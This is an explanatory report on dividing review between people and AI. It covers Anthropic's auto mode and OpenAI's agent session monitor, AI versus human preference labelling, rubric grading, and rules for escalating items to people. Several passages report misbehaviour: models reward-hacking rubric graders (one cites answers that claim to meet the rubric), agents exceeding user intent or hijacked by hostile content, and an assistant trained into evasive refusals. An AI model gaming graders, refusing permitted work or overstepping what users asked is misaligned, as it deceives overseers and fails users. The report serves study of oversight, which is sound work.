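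The testers also stopped fewer of the dangerous commands as sessions went on, from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the AI reviewer's rate stayed flat. Fatigue can't fully explain why the testers did worse than the AI, since even their early rate was less than a fifth of the AI's. Each tester saw only one planted command, so the early and late figures come from different people, and those who reached 50 prompts may be people who click through prompts faster.

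There are good reasons not to treat 13.6% as the catch rate of human review in general. The company that ran the comparison sells the product that performed better. The testers worked in a test environment with none of their own code at risk, and developers might well read more carefully when a command could wipe their own database. However, knowing that they were being evaluated may have made the testers more careful. The planted commands were also clearly dangerous, which probably favored a reviewer that works from a written list of dangerous things. The published account omits how often the testers rejected harmless commands, so the catch rates can't be weighed against false alarms.

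Anthropic also compared sessions from real use in May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. Of those with manual approval, 6.3% contained serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users chose their own mode, so those who approved by hand may have been doing riskier work. A model graded the harm, and the sessions came only from accounts that had agreed to share their data.

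Anthropic also arranged for outside companies to test auto mode. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, ran synthetic attacks against it, and the share it missed fell from 12% to 7% after Anthropic strengthened the reviewer. In another evaluation, none of 720 attempts to hijack Anthropic's latest models through hostile content succeeded in auto mode. Willison (2026), a software developer who had predicted a security disaster involving coding agents, wrote that he would like more independent confirmation of that result.

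Without AI review, there is often no review at all. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions began with permission prompts turned off, and about half of active users of the command-line version had written rules that let some commands run without asking. For those users, a reviewer that misses 17% of dangerous actions is a large improvement. When Anthropic introduced auto mode, it conceded that switching to it is arguably a step backwards for someone who checks every action carefully.

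The company still advises users to review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves. That advice seems odd if people catch 13.6% of dangerous commands, unless they read one important change differently from the fortieth routine prompt. Some indirect evidence suggests they do. Users reject only 3% of requests to approve a single action, but 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents before it starts work. Most single actions are harmless, so even a careful reviewer would reject few of them, and users may reject a safe plan because they want a different one. Still, reviewing a plan involves judging whether it matches what they want done, which users know better than any AI reviewer.

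### Review after the session at OpenAI

Auto mode and Auto-review both have to decide on an action before it runs. Auto-review is a separate agent that reviews actions that OpenAI's Codex proposes to take outside its sandbox. Trębacz and colleagues report that sessions stop for a person about 200 times less often with Auto-review than with manual approval, and that Auto-review stopped 90.3% of synthetic cases where an agent went further than the user wanted.

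OpenAI also reviews whole sessions of its internal coding agents once each session ends. IT Brief UK's *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* (2026) describes the system, which the company disclosed in March. An AI reviewer reads each session within 30 minutes of its end, looks for behaviour that conflicts with the user's intent or company rules, and assigns a category and severity level. People see only the sessions it marks as suspicious.

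In five months the system read tens of millions of sessions and raised about 1,000 alerts of moderate severity, many of them from deliberate tests by OpenAI staff. No real session reached the highest level. The alerts amount to fewer than one session in 10,000, or about seven a day, few enough for people to investigate properly. By comparison, the AI reviewer in the running example flags 660 outputs in every 10,000. People couldn't have read all of OpenAI's sessions, so the practical alternative to AI review was no review.

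The two companies give their reviewers different material. Auto mode withholds the agent's own explanations so that they can't sway the verdict. OpenAI's monitor reads everything, including the agent's reasoning and the results of its commands. With the full record of a session, it can detect a pattern across many actions that each look harmless, which a reviewer judging one action at a time might miss. But the monitor can't stop actions. If an action can't be undone, an alert half an hour later mainly helps people repair the damage and prevent the next case.

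A small number of alerts doesn't show that few sessions went wrong. IT Brief UK reports that the monitor flagged every incident that employees had separately reported, but employees can report only what they notice. OpenAI acknowledges that it can't yet confidently measure how much the monitor misses in real traffic.

The March figures also predate a shift to longer-running agents. In July, OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) described limited internal use of a model built for long tasks. The model failed in ways that earlier evaluations hadn't captured, and OpenAI paused access to it. Before restoring limited access, the company added monitoring of whole sequences of actions and gave users more visibility and control. An agent that works alone for longer can do more before a review at the end of the session, which strengthens the case for checking along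 the way.

### When a person and an AI beat the better of the two

It seems natural to have both a person and an AI review anything important. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments that each measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. The experiments were published between January 2020 and June 2023, and most used older kinds of AI.

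They compared the results using Hedges' *g*, which is roughly the difference between two average scores divided by the typical spread of individual scores. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect and 0.5 a medium one. On average, people with AI did better than people alone ($g = 0.64$), but worse than the better of the two working alone ($g = -0.23$).

The average hides two opposite results. When people were better alone, adding AI improved on both ($g = 0.46$). When the AI was better alone, adding people made the result worse than the AI's own ($g = -0.54$). One group of researchers had run the same experiment on different tasks, with an AI that was right 73% of the time on both of these:

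| Task | AI alone | People alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying birds in photographs | 73% | 81% | 90% |
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task can also tell when to trust the AI and when to overrule it, while people who are bad at the task overrule it at the wrong times. The experiments didn't test this explanation directly, but it fits both rows of the table.

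In more than 95% of the systems studied, the person had the final say, as when people clear an AI's flags. When the task was to choose among fixed options, as a reviewer does when accepting or rejecting an output, people and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone ($g = -0.27$). On tasks that involved creating something, they did slightly better, but the gain could not be distinguished from zero. Correcting a flawed report is closer to creation, so a person and an AI may work better together on repairing an output than on deciding whether to pass it.

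Newer models haven't changed the overall pattern. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) covers 420 papers on generative AI, almost none of which were in the earlier analysis. People with AI again did better than people alone ($g = 0.53$) but worse than the better of people alone and AI alone ($g = -0.35$). The second figure comes from only 54 experiments, because most researchers didn't measure the AI alone. Removing the outliers shrinks it to −0.20. AI agents did most of the searching and data extraction for this analysis, and the three researchers checked 30 papers at each stage, so some errors may remain.

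The 2026 analysis also found better results when people and AI handled different parts of a task. However, the experiments weren't designed to isolate the effect of dividing the work, and those that divided it may have differed from the others in other ways. In the 2024 analysis, only three experiments had assigned separate parts in advance, and their average gain could have been due to chance. Still, dividing the work avoids the problem in the hotel-review task, where a weaker judge could overrule a stronger one on the same question.

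In coding work, a natural division is for the user to approve the plan, which depends on what they want, and for the AI reviewer to check the hundreds of commands that follow. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production*, a promotional account of how customers use the product, describes an engineer at the self-driving company Nuro who works in a similar way. His team leaves agents running overnight on research tasks with a measurable score to improve. When Claude Code reviews a colleague's pull request on his behalf, he switches back to manual mode and reads each review before it goes out.

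A team can use Claude Code's settings to enforce part of its division of review between people and AI. A "deny" rule blocks a command in every mode, and some of Nuro's engineers use one for commands that delete whole folders. An "ask" rule sends a command to the user for approval even in auto mode, so a team could require a person to approve every change to its payments system and leave routine commands to the AI reviewer.

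## Dividing the labelling of training data

Software can check some of the answers that developers review for training the next model. It can compare a maths answer with the known solution and run tests on code. Summaries, medical advice and most conversation have no such test, so training depends on somebody's judgement of which answers are good.

Engineers call each judgement, usually a choice between two answers, a label. Developers use the labels to train a reward model, which gives every answer a score $r$. Training adjusts the scores so that the probability

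$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \sigma(r_A - r_B)$$

fits the labels as closely as possible. The function $\sigma$ turns the difference in scores into a probability, so equal scores give 50% and a lead of 2 gives about 88%. The main model then writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and further training makes the high-scoring kinds more common. Tens of thousands of labels can end up shaping every answer the model gives.

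A mistaken standard for labels can spoil a whole class of answers, whereas a reviewer's mistake in live review lets one bad output through. *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022) describes a case at Anthropic, where crowdworkers were asked to choose the more harmless of two answers. Few answers are more harmless than a refusal, so the labels probably rewarded refusals even if the workers followed their instructions perfectly, and the model became evasive on sensitive subjects.

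Random slips do less damage. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) treats an AI grader's score as a sum:

$$\text{score} = \text{true quality} + \text{bias} + \text{noise}$$

If labellers pick the wrong answer at random in 20 of 100 similar pairs, a model still learns the right lesson from the other 80 labels. But if they always prefer the longer answer, and the longer answer is worse in 60 of the pairs, the model learns the wrong lesson from most of the labels. *ABC-Align* (2026) describes AI labels as systematically rather than randomly wrong, while *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes human data as noisy but low in bias. As the evasive model shows, human labels are also biased if the instructions given to labellers are biased.

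### People label every pair

In the original arrangement, people make all the comparisons. The value of their labels depends on the information and tools they have. Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Skywork-Reward-V2*, had the same people label pairs in three ways and compared the resulting reward models. The starting model had an average benchmark score of 71.0. Labels from people who saw only the conversation and the two answers added 0.4 points. When people also had model-written notes on what a good answer needed, the gain was 1.1 points. It rose to 3.2 points when they followed a full protocol that had them look up facts with a search engine and test code with an AI's help. The protocol forbade them to leave the decision to a model, but they still used AI tools to produce these "human labels".

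### A model applies written principles

For Constitutional AI, Anthropic's researchers replaced some of the human labels with 16 written principles for choosing the less harmful of two answers. For each pair, software drew one principle at random and gave it to a model with the conversation and both answers. The model's probabilities for the two answers became the label, so the label also showed how close the choice was. The model made 182,831 comparisons of harmlessness this way, and people made 135,296 comparisons of helpfulness.

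Crowdworkers judged the resulting assistant less harmful than one trained on human labels for both qualities, and it was almost never evasive. However, the human harmlessness labels were collected under the flawed instruction, while the crowdworkers who judged the results were newly instructed to prefer answers that weren't evasive. The experiment therefore compared a corrected standard with a mistaken one, as well as AI labels with human ones. With too much training, the new assistant also scolded users or added stock reassurances.

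Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2023) made a more even comparison at Google in *RLAIF vs. RLHF*. Human evaluators preferred summaries from the model trained on AI labels to those from the starting model 71% of the time, against 73% for the model trained on human labels. For helpful conversation, the figures were 63% and 64%. Neither difference was statistically significant. In the harmlessness test, 88% of answers from the model trained on AI labels were harmless, against 76% for the model trained on human labels.

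An AI label cost an estimated 6 cents and a human label 67 cents. At those prices, Anthropic's 182,831 AI comparisons would have cost about $11,000, and the same number of human comparisons about $122,000. The difference matters most when a standard turns out to be wrong, because a developer can rewrite it and run the AI labelling again without hiring anyone.

### Scoring guides for each prompt

General principles can't specify what a good answer to a particular medical question contains. A rubric, a scoring guide usually written for one prompt, lists criteria and gives each a weight. A model marks each criterion as met or unmet, and the reward is

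$$\text{reward} = \frac{\text{weight of good features present} + \text{weight of bad features avoided}}{\text{total weight}}$$

Suppose a user asks whether two drugs are safe to take together. An answer earns 5 points for naming the main risk, 3 for advising a call to a pharmacist, and 2 for not inventing a dose. An answer that names the risk and does not invent a dose, but never mentions a pharmacist, scores 7 out of 10, or 0.7.

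Writing a rubric takes longer than choosing between two answers, but the developer can reuse it. If an expert needs 30 minutes to write one and 12 minutes to compare a pair (both invented figures), the rubric saves time from the third comparison on, and training can need far more than three. *Autorubric* (2026) describes a test that used about seven expert-written criteria per prompt. A model produced eight answers to each prompt in each of five passes, and grading them all cost about $12, or roughly a tenth of a cent per answer. The model's score rose at first but fell in the last two passes, and a check with a different grader was inconclusive.

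*Experts Rise Where LLMs Disagree* (2026) gives one of the few indications of how many hours experts need. It concerns codebooks, the written instructions for sorting data into categories. Several models labelled the same items, and experts looked only at those on which the models disagreed. This took a few hours of expert time and produced a better codebook than months of expert labelling and revision had.

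Many developers avoid the expense by having models write the rubrics too. *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) used models to turn reference answers into 7 to 20 criteria per prompt, because expert-written rubrics in medicine and science were scarce.

How well a model applies a rubric varies with the subject. Researchers often measure this with macro F1, a score from 0 to 1 that gives equal weight to met and unmet criteria. On expert-written rubrics for professional work, *PRBench* (2025) reports 0.80 between OpenAI's o4-mini and the experts, and 0.81 between experts. On a set of medical conversations, *JHealthBench-L* (2026) reports about 0.67 between AI graders and physicians, and 0.73 between physicians. On long research reports, *ResearchRubrics* (2025) reports 0.72 to 0.76 between AI graders and people, at least 0.12 below the best agreement between people. Agreement in *ResearchRubrics* was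 about 0.20 higher when graders answered yes or no than when they could give partial credit.

### Models that learn to please the grader

Those figures come from models that had not yet learned to tailor their answers to the grader. Training changes this, because it makes any answer that the grader scores too highly more common. Researchers call the result reward hacking.

In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained models at Scale AI, a company that sells training data. They used either a weak grader, GPT-4o-mini, or a strong one, GPT-OSS-120B, and had a panel of three leading models regrade the answers. Before training, the weak grader agreed with the panel on 83% of medical criteria. Of the criteria for which the model newly gained credit from the weak grader, all three panel models rejected 39% early in training and 65% by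 the end. With the strong grader, the share stayed between 15% and 21%. Developers often use weaker graders because they are cheaper.

Both graders made the same kinds of mistake. They gave credit when an answer met only half of a two-part criterion, when it implied something the criterion required it to state, or when it merely touched on the right topic. A rubric writer can prevent some of these mistakes by splitting two-part criteria. *OPD Before RL* (2026) describes a cruder trick, in which answers include a claim that they satisfy the rubric. There, regrading with instructions to ignore such claims cut the score from 0.83 to 0.42.

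A grader that makes no mistakes can still reward worse answers if the rubric leaves something out. On medical questions, Mahmoud and colleagues' panel preferred the model trained with the strong grader on 85.8% of prompts when it judged by the rubric, but preferred the untrained model on 78.4% when it judged without the rubric. Training had made the answers more complete, but also longer, less relevant and less accurate. About 90% of the rubrics' weight rewarded including something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, and under 9% penalised errors or padding.

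No person judged which of those answers were better, so the panel's preference for the untrained model could partly reflect its own biases. Models had also written the rubrics, but expert authorship alone doesn't fix the imbalance, because it is much easier to list what an answer should contain than every way it could mislead. Physician-written rubrics for medical conversations had a similar imbalance, with 76% of their weight on things to include.

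Developers can make a rubric harder to exploit by removing a random part of it at every training step, so that the model can't rely on the same criteria each time. Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) tested this method in *Rubric Dropout* and found that removing 30% to 50% of each rubric worked best. The method can't penalise a fault that the rubric never mentions.

### A router sends some pairs to people

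Lee and colleagues also tried pooling AI and human labels, which didn't improve on human labels alone. A router is meant to do better by choosing which pairs to send to people. In *RLTHF*, Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025) built a router at Microsoft that needs only a single feature of each pair.

First, a general model labels every pair of answers, and the developer trains a reward model on those labels. The feature is the gap between the reward model's scores for the answer the AI labeller chose and the one it rejected. A large positive gap means the label fits the pattern of the other labels, so the developer keeps it. A strongly negative gap means the label contradicts the pattern, so software reverses it. People label the pairs close to the cutoff for reversal, where the AI is often wrong but an automatic reversal would be risky. The developer then trains a new reward model on the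 human labels, counting each several times, and on the AI labels that look most reliable. After a few rounds, the final reward model labels the whole data set.

People labelled 6% of a set of assistant conversations and 7% of a set of summaries. The reward model's accuracy reached 89.6% on the conversations, compared with 74.7% for GPT-4o's own labels, and 88.0% on the summaries, compared with 78.8%. The researchers also trained models on each set of labels and measured how often their answers beat those of the starting model:

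| Who labelled the pairs | Conversations | Summaries |
|---|---|---|
| AI only | 49.2% | 59.2% |
| AI, with people on random pairs | 52.5% | 59.8% |
| AI, with people on the router's pairs | 58.1% | 62.3% |
| People only | 55.7% | 60.2% |

The router's lead over all-human labelling is only about two points, and an AI model judged the comparison, so the safer conclusion is that the router matched human labelling. Its advantage over random selection on the conversations is more convincing. At the running example's prices of $20 for a human check and 10 cents for an AI one, labelling 10,000 pairs would cost $200,000 with people alone, $1,000 with AI alone, and $13,000 with AI labelling every pair and people labelling 6% of them. Retraining the reward model would add to the $13,000.

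The gap estimates whether an AI label is wrong, which is only part of a human label's value. The gap is also small when two answers are about equally good, and a person's choice between them teaches the model little. *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain* (Xu, Lu and colleagues, 2025) separates these close calls from pairs unlike any in the reward model's training data, and sends only the unfamiliar pairs to a more expensive AI judge. The same rule could choose pairs for people to label.

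Human labels can also guide the AI in labelling other pairs. Liu and colleagues used software to look for pairs similar to those the reward model got wrong. A model then labelled these pairs, using the most similar human-labelled pairs as examples. Plain AI labelling had raised the reward model's score by 0.1 points, which could be chance, and adding the examples raised it by another 0.9. Direct human labelling raised it by 2.3. With this method and further automatic filtering, the team assembled 26 million training pairs, far more than people could have read.

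### Judgements that still need people

Developers often keep their labels private, as Bai and colleagues note, so outsiders can't say exactly which labels developers buy. Published experiments show that human judgement is hardest to replace in setting the standard itself. *Agreement Without Alignment* (2026) reports that when models clarified rubrics without human labels, AI judges agreed more with each other but no more with people. In *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026), a model's text at first scored 7.6 under model-written rubrics for scientific writing, while expert writing scored 3.4. After software used examples of expert work to revise the instructions for writing rubrics, the expert writing scored 5.0 and the model's text 2.7. The first rubrics had rewarded sections for trying to cover the whole paper, which experts avoid doing.

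People are also worth paying to label pairs that a model can't judge reliably. *MM-RLHF* (2025), which covers models that handle images as well as text, gives ambiguous or incomplete questions and closely matched answers as reasons to use human labellers. People will disagree about some of those pairs too, so a labeller who knows the field or can look something up is more useful to a developer.

Finally, developers need some human labels to check the AI's. In the Microsoft system, people check under 0.1% of the pairs, sampled from those where the AI's labels seem most reliable. If they disagree with the AI even there, the instructions are probably wrong, and rewriting them costs far less than correcting labels one at a time.

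## Setting the rule that sends an item to a person

The router in the Microsoft experiment chose which pairs of answers people should label. A company that reviews live outputs needs a similar rule, and the earlier condition for when a check is worth buying provides one. If the company ignores the small cost of a redo, it should send an item to a person when $p$, the probability that the item contains a serious error, is above the threshold

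$$p^* = \frac{c}{h \times M}$$

where $c$ is the cost of the check, $h$ is the share of errors a person catches and $M$ is the cost of a miss.

If a check costs $20 and catches 70% of bad outputs, the threshold is 2.9% when a miss costs $1,000 and 0.29% when it costs $10,000. Of the 9,340 outputs that the AI passed, 30 (0.32%) are bad. People should therefore read none of them if a miss costs $1,000. If a miss costs $10,000, people should read all of them, although the rate is only slightly above the threshold.

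But 0.32% is an average, and some of those outputs are riskier than others. Suppose the AI reviewer also gave each output a risk score, and that the 300 riskiest outputs it passed contained 15 of the 30 errors. Their error rate would be 5%, above both thresholds, and the rate among the rest would be 0.17%, below both. People should then read those 300 at either price:

| Who reads the outputs that the AI passed | Total at $1,000 a miss | Total at $10,000 a miss |
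|---|---|---|
| Nobody | $34,300 | $304,300 |
| People read the 300 riskiest | $29,853 | $205,353 |
| People read all 9,340 | $200,205 | $281,205 |

The savings depend on having a score that can find half the remaining errors in about 3% of the outputs.

### Where the probability comes from

The easiest way to get a score is to ask the AI reviewer how confident it is. Software can also use token probabilities, which a language model assigns to each word it might write next. If the model gives "pass" 97% and "fail" 3%, the software can take 97% as the model's confidence in passing the item.

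*Trust or Escalate* (Jung, Brahman and Choi, 2024) tested both scores on GPT-4-turbo, which had to pick the chatbot answer that people would prefer. A randomly chosen correct verdict had a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one 55% of the time for stated confidence and 64% of the time for token probabilities. A useless score would get 50%. Both scores also overstated the model's accuracy, and differed from it by about 22 percentage points on average.

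Another approach is to ask the model for the same judgement many times and check how often its answers agree. In *Reliable Self-Harm Risk Screening via Adaptive Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, Karnam and Joshi (2026) have a model label a text repeatedly until one label is clearly ahead. If no label is clearly ahead after a set number of calls, the text goes to the next of three AI steps and, after the third, to a clinician. On 161 AI-written responses about suicide and self-harm, the method wrongly flagged 9.5% of the safe ones, compared with 15.9% for a single call, and missed about as many unsafe ones as the single call did.

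The method guarantees, with high probability, that it either finds the label the model would give most often or escalates. That label can still be wrong, because a model can make the same mistake every time. Repeated calls are also expensive. A step needs about 90 calls when the most common label leads the next by 50 percentage points. At the running example's ten cents a call, those calls cost $9, nearly half the price of a human check.

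### Calibrating the score

A score is calibrated if its probabilities match actual frequencies, so that about 5% of the items scored at 5% risk are bad. To calibrate one, a company needs items that people have labelled. *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025) used GPT-4o to judge whether statements were true. It sorted the model's token probabilities into 200 bins and replaced each probability with the share of statements in its bin that were true. Using that many bins was possible because there were almost 42,000 labelled statements, and a company with 500 labels might manage only five.

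Calibration corrects the scores but doesn't change how they rank the verdicts. If right and wrong verdicts tend to get the same scores, every score range has about the same error rate, and no threshold can separate the right verdicts from the wrong ones.

The lower the acceptable error rate, the more items people have to label to confirm that a bin meets it. If they check about 100 items from a bin and find no errors, the company can be 95% confident that the bin's error rate is below 2.9%. Showing that it is below 0.29% would take more than 1,000 items with no errors. The labellers also have to be more careful than ordinary reviewers, since labellers who miss 30% of errors make the error rate look 30% lower than it is.

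### A second model that predicts errors

Bachar and colleagues, whose moderation study supplied the estimate of what a miss costs, trained a second model on labelled items to predict when the first is wrong. It is a ridge regression, which adds up weighted inputs and keeps the weights small to avoid fitting noise in the data. The inputs are the first model's token probabilities, its stated confidence and whether it marked the evidence or the policy as inconclusive. They also tried having the first model reason before answering, but this inflated its confidence.

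They tested the method on 1,680 English texts and 1,500 videos in 12 languages. When GPT-4o-mini judged the texts, a correct verdict outscored a wrong one 93% of the time with the second model and 84% with token probabilities alone. The published scores are enough to work out what happened to the 900 test decisions, 150 of which were wrong. The last column counts a miss as 1 and a review as 0.64, the paper's own ratio, and assumes that people are always right:

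| Rule | Sent to people | Errors among them | Errors released | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never escalate | 0 | 0 | 150 | 150 |
| Best rule using token probabilities | 331 | 117 | 33 | 245 |
| Second model | 148 | 105 | 45 | 140 |

The second model found nearly as many errors with fewer than half the reviews. Yet it was only slightly cheaper than sending nothing to people, because a review that costs 64% as much as a miss is worthwhile only when the probability of an error is above 64%. By the same calculation, at least four of the seven AI models tested on text would have been cheaper with no escalation. The paper's results don't show this because its formula counts each avoided loss twice. The double counting also halves the break-even probability to 32%, so too many items go to people.

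If a review cost 2% as much as a miss, as in the running example at $1,000 a miss, both rules would cost far less than never escalating. The token-probability rule would also cost less than the second model, because its 12 extra catches would save $12,000 and its 183 extra reviews would cost $3,660. A company that copies a rule therefore has to reset the threshold for its own costs of reviews and misses.

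On videos, with GPT-4o as the first model, adding the second model cut the number of items sent to people from 73 to 38 out of about 300. With two of the open models, Qwen3-14B and Llama, it did not reduce the number. Bachar and colleagues used a fixed number of errors in each test set to compare models fairly, so a real platform might have to send people a very different share of items.

### A chain of judges with a guarantee

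Jung and colleagues wanted a threshold with a guarantee. They began with a better confidence score, called simulated annotators. Software shows the model five examples of one person's past choices and has it judge a new pair of answers. The software repeats this with examples from four other people and averages the resulting probabilities, so confidence is low when the simulated annotators disagree.

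This cut GPT-4-turbo's average gap between confidence and accuracy on chatbot answers from about 22 points to under 10. Imitating particular people seems to explain only a little of the improvement, because the gap still fell to about 11 points when the researchers attached random choices to the examples.

They then arranged three models in a chain. Mistral-7B, which is small and cheap, judges every pair first. Pairs on which its confidence is too low go to GPT-3.5, and those that GPT-3.5 can't settle go to GPT-4. If GPT-4 isn't confident enough either, the chain gives no verdict, and somebody else has to decide. (Auto mode's quick filter and slower check also form a chain, but only flagged actions reach the slower check.)

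Software sets each model's threshold using a few hundred pairs that people have labelled, usually 500. It starts with a very strict threshold and counts how often the model disagrees with the majority of people on the pairs that meet it. From that count, it calculates the highest plausible value for the true disagreement rate. It keeps lowering the threshold as long as that value stays within the user's limit.

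Suppose the user accepts 10% disagreement and a 10% chance that the guarantee fails. If 100 pairs clear a threshold, the user can accept at most five disagreements. Six would suggest a true rate of 6%, but a true rate above 10% could still produce six or fewer more than 10% of the time.

In symbols, the guarantee is

$$P(\text{model agrees with people} \mid \text{confidence} \geq \lambda) \geq 1 - \alpha$$

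with probability at least $1 - \delta$, where $\lambda$ is the threshold, $\alpha$ is the accepted rate of disagreement and $\delta$ is the accepted chance of failure. Jung and colleagues tested this on Chatbot Arena, a collection of real conversations, with a target of 85% agreement. They repeated the test 1,000 times, with a different random set of labelled pairs each time:

| Method | Pairs judged | Runs that met the target |
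|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 judges everything | 100% | 0% |
| GPT-4, with its confidence taken at face value | 95.2% | 0.1% |
| GPT-4, with a threshold that just met the target on the labelled pairs | 60.9% | 54.4% |
| Chain with the guarantee | 63.2% | 91.0% |

A threshold that barely works on the labelled pairs fails on new pairs almost half the time. The chain judged slightly more pairs and met the target far more reliably. GPT-4 gave only 17.5% of the chain's verdicts.

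However, the chain cost 2.8 times as much as asking GPT-4 once about every pair, because each model judged a pair five times. Jung and colleagues report a saving of about 40% relative to asking GPT-4 five times. With one call per model and a target of 80%, the chain cost about a fifth as much as GPT-4 and judged 78% of the pairs.

The guarantee covers agreement with the majority of people, who can be wrong. It also covers the average over all the pairs that the chain judges, so agreement could be much lower on one kind of question. The undecided pairs are harder for people too: an average of 82% of annotators sided with the majority on them, compared with 90% on the pairs that the chain judged. One person's verdict on an undecided pair is therefore less reliable than usual.

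Cho and Sun (2026), in *Principled Human–AI Collaboration in Agentic Workflows*, provide a similar guarantee for systems that revise their work until an AI reviewer passes it. Allowing more attempts releases more answers without human review, but also gives wrong answers more chances to pass. Cho and Sun use expert labels to choose both the passing score and the number of attempts. In a test on questions about financial reports, they allowed an error rate of up to 5% among released answers. As the number of expert labels grew, the share of answers released rose from 2.5% to 24.2%, with an error rate of about 1.2%. Simple rules that relied on consistently high scores either exceeded the 5% limit or released at most 1.3% of answers.

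They also prove that the number of labels needed grows with the inverse square of the gap between the system's true error rate and the limit. If the limit is 5%, a system with a 4% error rate needs roughly four times as many labels as one with a 3% error rate. Extra AI computation cannot replace these labels, because running the system more often only measures how many answers pass, not how many are right.

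### When reviewer hours are fixed

A threshold assumes that the company can buy another check whenever one is worth having. Most teams have a fixed number of reviewers, and the items above the threshold may need more hours than they have. They should then review the items with the highest expected benefit per minute:

$$\text{benefit per minute} = \frac{p \times h \times M}{\text{minutes to check}}$$

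Suppose a long report has a 20% chance of containing a serious error, takes an hour to check, and is so complicated that a person would find the error only 40% of the time. A short invoice has an 8% chance of containing one, takes six minutes to check, and a person would find the error 80% of the time. If each missed error costs $1,000, an hour spent on the report prevents $80 of expected damage and an hour spent on ten such invoices prevents $640, but a rule that ranked items only by their chance of error would put the report first.

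The company can also use the ranking to decide how many reviewers to employ. If the last item that reviewers reach each week is worth $5 per minute of review and a reviewer costs $1.67 a minute, the company should hire more reviewers.

*Risk Is Not Review Value* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested a related ranking by "review value", which multiplies each answer's risk by the severity of the suspected error and by how easily someone could correct it from the available evidence. The benchmark had 720 answers to questions about financial tables and scientific claims, and half of the answers were wrong. If people had time to review only 20% of the answers, ranking by risk would give them about 142 wrong answers, and ranking by review value would give them 144. But the evidence supported a definite correction for only 43 of the wrong answers selected by risk, compared with 102 of those selected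 by review value.

That is good evidence that two queues with equally many errors can differ in how useful they are to work through. It is much weaker evidence of how people would perform, because no people took part. The researchers planted the errors and set the severity and ease of correction by hand for each type of error. When they raised the two factors behind ease of correction by 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1, the advantage disappeared. The main test also assumed that every answer took the same time to check, so it doesn't show how much a company would gain by ranking per minute.

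The benchmark also doesn't count blocking a wrong answer as a benefit if nobody can correct it. In the running example, a person who recognises a bad output can send it back to be redone for $5 without knowing the right answer. The review-value ranking left every answer that overstated the scope of its evidence unread, and it missed more of the severe errors overall than the risk ranking did. A team that can block outputs should therefore rank them by how likely a person is to recognise an error, which may be only weakly related to how easy the error is to fix.

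Assuming that every reviewer catches errors at the same rate is also a simplification. Learning-to-defer methods train a router on past decisions by the AI and by people to predict who will handle each item best. If every reviewer misses the same kind of error that the AI does, the router can learn that sending such an item to a person wastes time.

A basic router might send every difficult payment to the reviewer who is best at payments, even if she can read only 40 a day. As Park and colleagues note, Alves and colleagues added workload limits in 2024. With such limits, software assigns a whole batch at once to minimize expected cost while keeping every reviewer within capacity. If 60 payments need review, she should get the 40 for which choosing her over a colleague reduces expected cost the most, which may not be the 40 riskiest.

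### Letting the AI decide when it is confident

Agarwal and colleagues tested an escalation rule in an online fact-checking experiment. In the first stage, 1,501 participants each judged whether 30 statements were true. They saw GPT-4o's calibrated probability that each statement was true and earned 35 cents for each correct answer. Participants were more accurate than the AI only when this probability was between 33% and 69%. Outside that range, they would have done better if they had copied the AI. When the probability was near 50%, they were right 62% of the time.

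In the second stage, new participants tried several arrangements. The times below are averages over all statements, including those that no person saw:

| Who decides | Correct | Human time per statement |
|---|---|---|
| People, without the AI's probability | 68.9% | 48 seconds |
| People, with the AI's probability | 72.3% | 45 seconds |
| AI alone | 73.3% | None |
| AI when confident, otherwise people without its probability | 74.7% | 16 seconds |
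| AI when confident, otherwise people with its probability | 74.9% | 20 seconds |

Letting the AI decide the cases it was confident about gave the best accuracy and cut human time by more than half. On the uncertain cases, showing people the AI's probability made no measurable difference, which makes sense because a probability near 50% contains very little information.

When people had to decide every case, as the law sometimes requires, seeing the AI's probability helped them. Showing it as one of three risk levels worked as well as giving the exact number. People still did worse than the AI alone because they gave too little weight to its probability. Agarwal and colleagues attribute this mainly to participants' overconfidence in their own research rather than to distrust of the AI. Statements that participants called definitely false were true 29% of the time. Participants also spent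 about 40% less time on a statement when the AI rated it certain to be true than when the AI gave it a 50% probability.

Other experiments had similar results. In *Fine-Grained Appropriate Reliance* (2025), 233 people who checked facts with an AI's help were right 66% of the time, while the AI alone was right 70%. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues concluded from hospital data in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (2023) that cases should usually go either to a person or to an AI, and rarely to a person with an AI's help.

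The 33% to 69% range maximises accuracy without accounting for the cost of human time. At $20 an hour, the 16 seconds in the table would cost about $6 for each additional correct answer, so a company that loses little money from a wrong answer should send people a narrower range. The range is also specific to lay participants and a model from 2024. When Agarwal and colleagues repeated the calculation for GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading model in mid-2026, the best rule sent far fewer statements to people and was barely more accurate than the AI alone.

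### How the rule fails

An escalation rule can't catch an error that the AI is confident about. In the running example, the 300 outputs that the risk score sent to people contained 15 of the 30 remaining errors, and the other 15 went out unread. A lower threshold may not help much, because a confident error can score the same as thousands of good outputs. To find such errors, people have to audit a random sample of the items that the rule didn't send them.

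The queue can also grow faster than people can clear it. If people reviewed all 660 of the AI's weekly flags at 12 minutes each, the work would take 132 hours. Three reviewers working 40 hours each could clear 600, so the backlog would grow by 60 items a week. After ten weeks, a new item would wait a week. The company has to decide in advance what happens to items that nobody reaches. It could hold back anything hard to undo, such as a payment, and let the AI's verdict stand for the rest.

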